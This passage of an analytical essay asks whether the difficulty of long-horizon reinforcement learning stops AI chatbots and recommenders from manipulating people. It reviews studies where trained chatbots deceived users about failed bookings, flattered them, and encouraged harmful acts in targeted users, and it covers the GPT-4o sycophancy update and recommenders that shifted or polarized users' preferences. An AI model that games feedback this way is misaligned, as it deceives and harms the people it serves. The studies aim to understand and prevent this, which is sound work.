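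People also can't be returned to an earlier state, which some methods for long horizons require. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (Saleh, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that estimates the effect of an action by returning the system to a state it has already visited, trying a different action there and comparing the results. The method reduced the noise that random exploration adds to training, and it outperformed standard methods on a simulated robot task lasting 8,000 steps. A person who has read a post can't unread it, so a feed can only compare her with similar people.

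The cost of feedback depends on who provides it. If a company hires people to rate conversations of ten minutes each, a million conversations take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. With the earlier figures, the six-step strategy would appear once in those million conversations on average. A platform gets its users' clicks for free, so cost limits training on hired raters far more than training on the public. The delay limits both.

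With simulated users, like those in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, developers don't have to wait for real people or pay them, and can return to an earlier point in an interaction to try something else. But a strategy that works on simulated people may fail on real ones. This mismatch may give people some protection, though less as simulations improve.

### Whether the horizon itself is the problem

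Theorists disagree less about the difficulty of long horizons than their main results suggest. Saleh and colleagues describe the pessimistic side, where worst-case analyses suggest that the amount of experience RL needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, a problem researchers sometimes call the curse of horizon.

*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proves a much more favorable result for tabular problems, which have few enough states and actions to list in a table. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that even for these problems, the number of episodes needed (complete runs of H steps) must grow at least polynomially with the horizon H. The paper refutes this by giving an algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − δ, finds a policy within ε of the best one, using a number of episodes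 polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, log H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

The horizon appears only inside logarithms in the exact bound, so lengthening it from 10 steps to 100,000 multiplies the bound by at most 125. Linear growth would multiply the bound by 10,000.

This is consistent with the q^N calculation, which assumes that the system acts at random and has to find the whole strategy in a single episode. The algorithm instead records what followed each action in each state and combines these records to simulate policies it has never tried. It can therefore evaluate a six-step strategy without having seen all six steps in the same episode.

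Bob's case, with two states and two actions, meets the theorem's conditions. Rewards must never be negative and must add up to at most 1 in each episode, but adding 100 to every reward and dividing by 200H achieves this without changing which policy is best. A system using this algorithm would therefore not get stuck as the earlier learner did. That learner adjusted its policy in small steps toward whatever gave the most reward under its current policy. GRPO works in much the same way, so language models trained with it could realistically get stuck too, but this isn't inherent to the problem.

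The findings of Motwani and colleagues are compatible with those of Wang, Du and colleagues. The exponential result in *H1* applies to a particular kind of training, with a reward only at the end, while the logarithmic result concerns what some algorithm could achieve in a small, well-defined problem. Together, the results support premise 1 for common training methods but undermine it for RL in general.

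The theorem doesn't make long campaigns easy to learn in practice. It counts episodes regardless of their length, so it doesn't account for the delay in feedback from real people. The algorithm also has to evaluate an enormous set of policies, which would take far too much computation outside toy problems. The bound grows with the fifth power of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of actions. For a feed that sorted people into 30 states and chose among 5 kinds of post, those two factors alone would multiply to about 15 billion.

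A fuller description of a person makes this much worse. If her reaction depends on everything she has seen, thirty evenings with only two possible selections each give more than a billion histories. A chatbot can say almost anything at every turn, so its problem is even further from fitting in a table. In both cases, the variety of people and possible actions may be a bigger obstacle than the length of the campaign. That obstacle shrinks if a system can apply what it learned from one person to others like her.

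## Manipulation that needs no long-horizon training

Premise 2, that harmful manipulation needs long-horizon strategies, is false for any manipulation that earns reward within the same conversation, because there is then almost no delay between the manipulation and its reward. Even when manipulation takes a long campaign, a short training horizon may not prevent it, because the metric developers choose, or the way they select among trained systems, can introduce a longer horizon.

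### Training a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn harmful ways to please its users in conversations of one or two turns. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, and set up four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Turns | What tends to earn a good rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | supporting the user's wish to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful |
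| Booking assistance | 2 | not admitting that the booking tool has failed |
| Advice on an action | 2 | getting an undecided user to try something harmful, which she then enjoys |
| Political questions | 1 | agreeing with the user's opinions |

Another language model wrote roughly 128,000 openings for these conversations, so the chatbot never got the same one twice. A different model played the user and rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.

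In each round of training, the chatbot held 160 conversations per environment. The ten rated highest counted as thumbs up and the ten rated lowest as thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method designed for separate good and bad examples rather than comparisons between two answers, then made the chatbot's replies in the good conversations more likely and those in the bad ones less likely. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

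KTO explores only through chance variation between replies, and the chatbot's safety training discouraged the replies that users would rate highest. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, which surprised Williams and colleagues. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up small changes in harmless replies that raise the rating a little.

A simplified calculation shows how small changes can add up. Suppose that the ratings of a chatbot's replies follow a bell curve. The best sixteenth then average about two standard deviations above the mean. If each round moves the mean a quarter of the way toward the average of the best sixteenth, and the spread stays the same, ten rounds move the mean by almost five standard deviations. At the start, fewer than one reply in two million would have scored as high as this new mean, so the chatbot would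 have been very unlikely to find such a reply by trying replies at random.

This works only if each small step toward manipulation earns a better rating than the one before. For a gambler, a slightly more indulgent reply has to be rated slightly higher than a sober one, and a still more indulgent reply higher again. Bob's case is harder to learn because the first exposure loses 100 points, and any gain comes only later. Credit assignment is also easy in conversations like the gambler's, since a rating can only be due to one or two replies.

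### What the chatbot learned

Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the conversations about actions, and on the political questions, where it was already quite sycophantic (it told users what they wanted to hear). After training, its rate of harmful replies to susceptible users, as judged by another language model, reached 100% on the most harmful therapy topic.

In one of these conversations, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets says she is thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever, describes the theft as a temporary loan and advises her on how to hide it.

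In the booking conversations, the chatbot learned three ways to avoid admitting the error. It might claim that the booking had gone through, act as if it had never tried to book, or cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. When users were undecided about smoking or gambling, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the users much more likely to go ahead.

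A defender of premise 2 could say that much of this is flattery, not manipulation. That is fair for the political questions, where a user who hears her own opinion repeated may not change at all, but not for the bookings or the undecided users. In the bookings, the chatbot gives people a false belief to get a better rating. It steers the undecided users toward a harmful choice by hiding what they would need to know. This second strategy takes two steps, since the chatbot hides the information in one turn and gets much of the reward in the next, but the chatbot still learned it with KTO.

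The habit could also spread to conversations in which training had never rewarded it. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained only to advise undecided users lied consistently when they tested it on conversations about bookings.

A chatbot need not plan in order to manipulate someone, though Premise 2 may seem plausible because people who manipulate others usually have a plan. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of a plan by asking a chatbot trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In one example, it described a dose of methamphetamine as what a tired restaurant owner needed to keep his job. It often also showed a willingness to deceive the user for his own supposed benefit. Written reasoning can misrepresent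 how a model arrives at its answer, so this doesn't rule out a hidden plan. But training gives no reason to expect one, because it only had to make well-rated replies more common.

### Two users in a hundred

At first, all the simulated users gave gameable feedback, meaning they could rate harmful replies highly. This is unrealistic for therapy, because many people would rate honest advice above encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore trained more chatbots on a mixture of gameable and non-gameable users. The chatbots could read a short profile of each user, which hinted that the user either was easily led or made their own decisions.

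Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior with them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as that share fell.

This bears on Groff's argument that the gain from changing people would be negligible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouraging a relapse raises the rating by 3 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 3 points with others. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that encourages everyone loses an average of 2.88 points per conversation, while one that encourages only gameable users gains an average of 0.06. An analyst looking at average ratings could easily miss that gain, but it comes from a 3-point gain with each user whose profile shows he is easily led. Training can pick up that larger gain if it treats these profiles as a separate case.

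The chatbot did not need any information about gullibility to tell the two groups apart. In a follow-up experiment in which half the users were gameable, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in people who liked red and not in people who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that when a user is described as gullible, a safety-trained model is more careful at first, so it produces fewer harmful replies for training to reinforce. If so, safety training does hinder exploration, but an irrelevant cue can provide a way around it.

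Another version had no profiles and identical opening messages for both groups, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from the conversation itself. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. These rates probably depend on how common gameable users are. In the invented example, a chatbot that can't tell users apart at all gains from encouragement only if more than half of them are gameable. So if the stakes are equal on both sides, having few gameable users protects people from a system that has no information about them, but much less from one that remembers their earlier conversations.

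Paid raters are safer in this respect. A model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### What the simulations leave open

The experimenters instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the results can't show how often real people do so. They do show that a simple training method finds such replies once they are rewarded, which is the point premise 2 depends on.

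Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. No real booking tool fails every time, and people who take up a harmful habit don't reliably enjoy it and then give the chatbot higher ratings. They say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. They add that, given the result with 2% of users, feedback of this kind from a small minority is enough for the behavior to emerge. They also cite a study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback taught language models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions.

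Replacing KTO with a method that imitates only the best-rated conversations led to similar behavior, though more slowly and less reliably. Three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

A larger gap is that the experiments did not test slow changes in what people want. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering" because the older term, "tampering", suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. Their chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users had before the conversation began.

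They also tried longer horizons, of up to ten steps, in exploratory runs. Training became so unstable that harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their multi-step training method. As it stands, the result supports premise 1, since researchers looking for manipulation found it easily at one or two steps but did not find significantly more with longer horizons. The study therefore provides evidence against premise 2, but also some evidence that this kind of training could not produce long campaigns of manipulation in 2024.

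### The GPT-4o update

While writing their paper, Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is at most weak evidence that the training contributed, because the cases are few and companionship apps may attract more vulnerable people to begin with.

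A clearer case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had not intended any of this and acknowledged that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

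OpenAI traced the problem partly to the reward. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

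This episode fits the experiments with simulated users well, and it involved real users and one of the world's most widely used chatbots. The behavior didn't require a sustained campaign, because a user can reward a flattering reply as soon as she reads it. Unlike in the experiments, the thumbs data were one signal among several. OpenAI also weakened its primary signal in the same update that added them, so the episode doesn't show what either change would have done alone. The explanation comes from OpenAI itself, and it describes how the model behaved without measuring how many people it influenced.

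User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the model, which had already learned to please users. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, the company's offline evaluations missed the problem, and it had told its testers to focus on tone and style but hadn't mentioned sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of good results in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who get the new version with those of users who keep the old one.

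One of OpenAI's planned remedies was to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should discourage replies that, like clickbait, people enjoy today and regret next month, but it can also reward a chatbot for changing what satisfies people. A company could therefore introduce a long horizon without setting one in its training code.

### A long horizon hidden in the metric

Carroll and colleagues make this kind of argument about recommender systems. Their example is YouTube in 2016, which used a model to predict how long a person would watch over a whole session. Such a system looks myopic because it chooses one item at a time, always the one with the highest prediction, and does no planning.

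The system has two parts. One is a predictor, Q̂(s, a), which estimates the long-term metric when the system shows item a to a person in situation s. The other is the rule for choosing, which simply takes the item with the highest estimate:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q̂(s, a)

The company deploys this rule, records what people do, trains the predictor further on the new records and deploys the rule again with the updated predictions. How long someone watches after a given video depends on what the system recommends next. Each prediction therefore estimates what happens if the system shows item a now and then continues with its current policy, even though no part of this loop explicitly includes future steps.

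In RL, this step is called policy evaluation. Choosing the item with the highest estimate is policy improvement, because the new policy does at least as well as the old one if the estimates are accurate. Alternating between the two steps is a standard way to solve an RL problem. With accurate enough estimates, this loop ends at the same policy that RL would find by maximizing the long-term metric directly.

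Bob's case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose he and people like him use a system in sessions of ten steps, and the metric is the total reward over the rest of the session. As in the earlier calculation, inaction gives no reward. At first the system leaves people alone except for rare random exposures, and some people arrive already influenced. The table gives the predictions at the start of a session after each round of data, ignoring the effect of later random exposures.

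| Situation and choice | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, expose | −100 | 800 |
| Natural Bob, leave alone | 0 | 0 |
| Influenced Bob, expose | 100 | 1,000 |
| Influenced Bob, leave alone | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, the system almost always returns to inaction after an exposure, so exposing natural Bob appears to lose 100 in reward and lead to nothing. But the predictor does learn that exposing people who are already influenced earns reward, and the system starts to expose them at every step. In the second round, the rare random exposures of natural Bob are therefore followed by nine more that earn 100 each, and the predicted total reward for exposing him rises from −100 to 800. From the third round on, the system converts him deliberately.

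This system switches completely to whichever choice has the higher estimate, whereas the earlier learner adjusted its policy in small steps and could get stuck. The engineers never designed this system to plan, and they might sincerely describe it as myopic.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender may be best thought of as the longest horizon among the metrics it optimizes. They had heard from people in industry that some practitioners already knew this, but they knew of no published argument for it, so they supplied one.

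They also give several reasons for caution. Accurate estimates are hard to get in practice. Users and content change between rounds, so the system always learns from partly outdated data. Real platforms also filter and reorder recommendations, for instance to add variety. Nobody had studied how much these factors limit the influence that such systems learn to exert.

Watch time per session covers minutes or hours, so by this argument YouTube's 2016 system had a horizon of one sitting, far too short for the invented thirty-evening campaign. Retraining on a longer-term metric, such as whether someone still uses the service after three months, can bring back the incentive for long campaigns. But most of the obstacles to learning them would remain. Feedback would be as slow and noisy as before, and the records would still have to contain something like the campaign.

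### Selection among learners

A long horizon can also come from outside the learner. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can improve their results by changing the people or data they will deal with later. They call an incentive revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would learn to act on it, and hidden if it wouldn't.

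Hiding an incentive from the learner protects people better, in one way, than the obstacles to long-horizon learning do. Even with more data or a larger network, the learner would not discover the incentive, because it never receives the information it would need. But this protection depends on the whole training process being myopic.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current and previous moves.

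| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −0.5. Cooperation gives up reward now to create a better situation later, as the political campaign does, so it stands for the behavior that a designer wants to prevent. A learner that values only the current reward should defect, and it passes the test if it does.

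Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that companies and researchers use to tune learners. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Each learner was still fully myopic and the reward was the same, but the population often learned to cooperate. This happened more often with large populations, of up to 1,000 learners, and with short intervals between replacements.

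This happens because selection depends on consequences that the individual learner ignores. By the time learners are compared, a defector's earlier defections have lowered its own score, while a cooperator's earlier cooperation has raised its score. The cooperator therefore scores higher and gets copied, even though no learner took the future into account.

More surprisingly, cooperation also emerged when selection took place after every step, so that the outer process had no longer a horizon than the learners did. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because successive moves are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to be in the better situation, and selection favors them as a result.

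To check this, they tried a simple learner with no selection process around it. It kept a running average of the reward from each move, valued only the current reward and usually made the move with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time, and the cooperation persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. When such a learner switches to defecting, the first defection earns a reward of 0.5 but each later one loses 0.5, which can pull the average for defecting back below that for cooperating. Without a specially chosen starting point, the learner always defected. Even so, the result shows that setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee myopic behavior.

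### Selection in a simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At every step the system recommends an article to one user and tries to predict what she will click on. Her interest in the recommended topic then grows at the expense of her other interests, and users of her type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like that topic. The system can raise its accuracy by predicting better, by narrowing people's interests, or by keeping the users who are easy to predict and losing the rest.

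They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which favored the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With this training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and more overall, and the mix of users shifted sooner. The platform typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

This is close to the mechanism that Russell described, in which algorithms make people more predictable. The experiment can't show that this mechanism operates in real feeds, because Krueger and colleagues built the effects of recommendations on users into the model. They wanted to test whether selection would make the changes larger, and it did so only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less change in users than ordinary training. The results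 also held only if the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users could change faster than their interests. Losing users who are hard to predict also isn't the same as manipulating them, though both make the audience easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward to improve its copy, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the learner that made the sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

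In the news model, context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under population-based training. Without such training, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. Krueger and colleagues believe the method doesn't suit this case because the copies of the platform start with the same users but drift apart, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience may be wrong for the next. A real platform would have the same problem if it rotated its models among groups of users who had grown different.

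Companies also select among systems without using population-based training. If a platform runs A/B tests on several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the best results, the length of the test acts as a horizon, even if every version is myopic. Suppose one version of the invented feed happens to show people strident political posts for thirty evenings. It would lose 28 clicks per person in a two-week test and be dropped, but in a test of 100 evenings it would gain 150 clicks per person and be kept.

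Such a test can only choose among existing versions, so someone or something would first have to produce a feed that behaves like this. Krueger and colleagues found that selection revealed hidden incentives most readily when there were many learners and frequent comparisons. A company that compares three or four versions a few times a year applies far less selection pressure than one that automatically tests hundreds of variants every week. The second company is much closer to the conditions under which the myopic learners in that study began to act for the long term.

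## What recommender systems show, in simulation and in use

Since at least 2018, companies have openly used RL to optimize feeds and notifications for longer-term results. Because real people use these systems, they could provide a better test of premise 1 than a simulated feed can. But the companies' published results measure how much people use a product, not what they come to want. In a simulation, researchers can know users' preferences exactly, but only because they wrote the rules by which those preferences change.

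### Discount factors as horizons

Many of these systems have no fixed horizon. Training weights a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to 1. With γ = 0, the system is myopic. For higher values, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as a rough horizon. It is 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 20 for 0.95 and 100 for 0.99.

A small change in the discount factor γ can determine whether influencing a person raises the discounted total of clicks. The invented thirty-evening campaign loses 2 clicks an evening while it runs and gains 3 an evening afterward. If each evening is one step and the person never leaves, the discounted loss is 2(1 − γ³⁰)/(1 − γ) and the discounted gain is 3γ³⁰/(1 − γ). The gain is larger only if γ³⁰ exceeds 0.4, or γ exceeds about 0.97. At γ = 0.95 the campaign loses 31 clicks and gains 13, and at γ = 0.99 it loses 52 and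 gains 222.

### Preferences on a circle

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users. Each user's preference and each item of content has a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

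At each step, the recommender offers one of six mixes of content, and the user picks an item, usually one that suits her. Her preferences then tend to shift toward those she expects the feed to satisfy. This rule comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences and would rather like what is available.

In the simulation, all users start with preferences near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences move to around 80 degrees choose more consistently, and those who reach 270 degrees choose more consistently still. A recommender gets more engagement from consistent users, so it gains by moving users' preferences to either of those angles. This incentive is the mechanism Russell describes, and it was built into the simulation deliberately.

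Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL method, to train one recommender with γ = 0.99 and another with γ = 0. They then used three measures to score the items that users picked.

| Whose preferences score the items | Myopic recommender | RL recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
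| Those she would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The RL recommender got 31% more engagement, but the items users picked had an average value of zero when judged by their initial preferences. It had moved most users into one region of the circle. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far, so some of the shift required no planning. When the reward also included the two lower measures, the RL recommender kept users much closer to their initial preferences, and engagement fell to 5.28.

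The experiment shows that ordinary RL can find a way to shift preferences, but the setup made the search easy. The recommender had only six actions, and the records of simulated behavior were ten steps long. To speed up training, the recommender also received estimates of each user's preferences from a model with exact information about how the users change. A real feed has no such model. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which an RL system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not all real settings will be like it.

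### A recommender that polarizes its users

In another simulation, the recommender had to infer what type of user it had before it could influence them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) used five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender showed a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned 1 point per click, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, so late clicks counted almost as much as early ones.

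The strongly left-wing user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on other articles with probability 0.1. Each right-wing article she sees multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing ones by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a probability of 0.75. The same rule applies to right-wing users, with left and right swapped. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

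The trained recommender used the same strategy on all four left- and right-wing users. For about the first quarter of the session, it tested their reactions. In the second quarter it mostly showed them articles from the other side, and in the second half it showed them articles from their own side, which they now liked even more. It did the same with users who were not in its training. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist, whom no article could polarize.

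A crude recommender that chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training settled on polarization even though a safer policy with a similar reward was available. But the crude policy may polarize users too. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the click probability by 1.1, an invented figure. The ten random articles include 3.3 right-wing ones on average, which raise the left-wing user's probability from 0.4 to about 0.55. If the policy then identifies her side correctly, it earns about 13.3 clicks in total. A policy that deliberately uses 7 articles to test her, 8 to polarize her and 15 to collect the resulting clicks earns about 13.8.

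On these figures, a policy that influences the user by accident gets most of the benefit. Groff's doubt about the size of the gain looks reasonable here, though the user becomes more polarized either way.

The choice of algorithm is more relevant to premise 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward of each action in each situation. Industrial systems usually replace the table with a neural network, a method called deep Q-learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided deep Q-learning because it might have settled on a good, safe policy even when polarization would have earned more reward. They wanted to know whether the incentive existed, so they deliberately removed this safety margin.

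A table would be too large for a real feed. The one in this simulation needs a row for every possible combination of articles shown and clicked from each source, or about 1.9 million rows. With ten sources instead of three, it would need about 47 trillion. A neural network can handle more situations by treating similar ones alike, but then it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

### What Facebook and YouTube optimized

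Facebook used RL to decide whether to send or drop push notifications. *Horizon* (2018), by Gauci, Conti and colleagues, describes Facebook's platform for training such systems. The notification system first learned from the records of an older system that did not use RL. Facebook then let it handle a fraction of real traffic and retrained it daily on the results of its own decisions. In a live test, it at first performed about as well as the older system and soon did better on the metric it was trained to raise.

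The two systems differed in how they learned as well as in how far ahead they looked, so this comparison doesn't show that looking ahead produced the gain. A myopic system retrained every day on its own data might also have improved.

Horizon includes a tool that checks, before engineers train anything, whether the system's actions change the situations it will face later and whether those changes help predict reward. If the check finds no such effect, the engineers can use a simpler myopic method. An apparent effect could be a change in a person's preferences, but it could also be a change in how many notifications she has already had that day.

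In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues published an account of YouTube's best-known RL system. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system chose among about a million videos based on a person's watch history and was one part of a larger recommender. The key metric was the time people spent watching.

Chen's system learned from records of what an older system had shown, which makes long campaigns hard to learn for a reason specific to this method. To judge a new policy from old records, training weights each record by a ratio, the probability of the recorded choice under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a sequence of choices, it has to multiply the ratios together. If the old feed showed strident political posts on one evening in ten and the new one would show them every evening, each ratio is 10, and the product for a thirty-evening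 campaign is 10³⁰. The old records are very unlikely to contain such a campaign, and if they did, it would outweigh all the other records.

Engineers therefore drop most of the ratios. Chen's method keeps only one, according to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026). Training then credits an evening of political posts with what followed under the old feed, which usually went back to other content the next day. The campaign looks like a loss, as exposing natural Bob did in the first round of retraining. Later rounds can correct this if the system is redeployed and trained on its own records.

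YouTube also tested a longer horizon directly, in a live test described in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019). The existing recommender ranked videos by predicted immediate engagement. The test replaced it with SlateQ, which added up expected engagement over a person's later visits, up to a fixed number of days. This test comes closer than Facebook's to isolating the effect of the horizon, but it too measured engagement.

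### Training a feed to bring people back

The clearest case of a long-term objective is a system on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained it to reduce the time between a person's visits. The system discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per visit, so its horizon is roughly 20 visits.

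They met several of the obstacles that premise 1 relies on. Whether someone comes back depends partly on events outside the app, very active users come back anyway, and the reward arrives hours or days late. Their remedies included the following:

- To reduce noise, they divided the actual time until a person's return by a prediction of it.
- They trained separate policies for more and less active users.
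- They added immediate rewards for watching and interacting, along with a bonus for trying unfamiliar situations.
- They gave less weight to records that differed too much from what the current policy would do.

In a simulator built from real usage records, users returned after an average of 2.001 days with a basic version that looked only one visit ahead. Making that version look further ahead, with γ = 0.9, reduced the average to 1.961 days. The full system, which included the remedies, reduced it to 1.892 days, so the remedies helped more than looking further ahead. For this objective, ordinary engineering overcame some of the difficulty.

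A test on the real app compared the system with a simpler method of tuning the feed. After about 100 days, people in the RL group opened the app 0.45% more often, which is about one extra visit a month for someone who opens it 200 times a month. The number of daily users rose by 0.2%.

The system set eight weights that determined how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and so on counted in the ranking, and other models made the predictions. The system couldn't choose a topic, political or otherwise, so it had little room to invent a campaign. It could learn that someone returns sooner if the feed favors videos she is likely to comment on. Favoring those videos might make her angrier or more attached to the app, but the published results don't include measurements of either.

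Cai and colleagues found that 0.95 worked better than other values. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022), live experiments also favored 0.95 for watch time, but the best value for interactions such as likes was 0. There may have been little to gain from planning for later likes, or a longer horizon may have made training too noisy to find the gain. Only in the second case would the difficulty of training provide a safety margin, and we can't tell from the choice of value which case applies.

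Newer systems don't necessarily optimize for longer-term results. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes another Kuaishou recommender, where RL raised watch time by 0.21% on the main app and 0.71% on a lighter version. But Matveev and colleagues point out that OneRec's training rewards agreement with a model that scores recommendations, rather than long-term results. RL can optimize for immediate rewards alone, so a company's announcement that it uses RL is little evidence of how far ahead its system optimizes.

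Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian company VK, wrote in 2026 that the models that pick candidate items are still usually trained myopically. Their alternative for music looks about ten tracks ahead. In estimates from recorded data, it did better over a session than the usual methods, but they haven't reported a test on real listeners. They also tried simulating a listener's future responses before each recommendation and choosing the track with the best predicted total. More simulation gave better totals without further training, though they used the same model of the listener to choose the tracks and to score the results.

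### The strategy that the Delft agents missed

The most direct evidence for the skeptic seems to come from a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pantea, 2022). Pantea trained SlateQ and a simpler related algorithm on simulated users with shifting interests. Each user starts with 500 units of time and spends some on every item. Good items restore part of that time, so a recommender that guides users toward quality can keep them longer.

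Neither system learned to do this. SlateQ got 9% to 14% more engagement than random recommendations, mainly by matching users' interests. The items it recommended had an average quality of 0.67 to 0.68, hardly better than the 0.64 to 0.66 of random ones. Pantea concludes that the systems behaved myopically and failed to make the trade-off that would have worked better in the long term.

This result is probably due to the discount factor, not to RL missing a long-horizon strategy. The thesis reports results only for γ = 0.5. An item takes up at most about 5 units of time on average, so 500 units last for about a hundred items or more. Time that a good item gives back at the start of a session becomes useful only when the original 500 units would have run out. At γ = 0.5, a reward a hundred steps away has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, so even a perfect learner would have ignored it.

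The table puts this study next to the others. The horizons are rough, and a step means something different in each case.

| System | One step | γ | Rough horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated preferences on a circle | one mix of content | 0.99 | 100 steps |
| Simulated political users | one article | 0.999 | 1,000 steps, cut off at 30 |
| Delft simulation | one pair of items | 0.5 | 2 steps |
| Kuaishou retention system | one visit | 0.95 | 20 visits |
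| VK music recommender | one track | 0.9 | 10 tracks |

The simulations that found influence used much higher values of γ than the one that didn't. They also differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the theory, in which a short enough horizon removes the incentive to influence people slowly. The two systems trained on real usage have values in between. At either value, the invented campaign would not increase discounted reward, even with one step per evening, though a faster or more rewarding campaign might. So for now, some of people's protection may come from the discount factors that engineers choose, which they can change in a minute.

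The strategy the learner missed would also have been good for users. A learner that can't find long campaigns of manipulation may be equally unable to find long-term ways to serve people better.

### What a change in users would prove

Researchers don't yet know whether real recommenders learn to change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The 2024 paper on changing reward functions, also led by Carroll, still treated this as an open empirical question.

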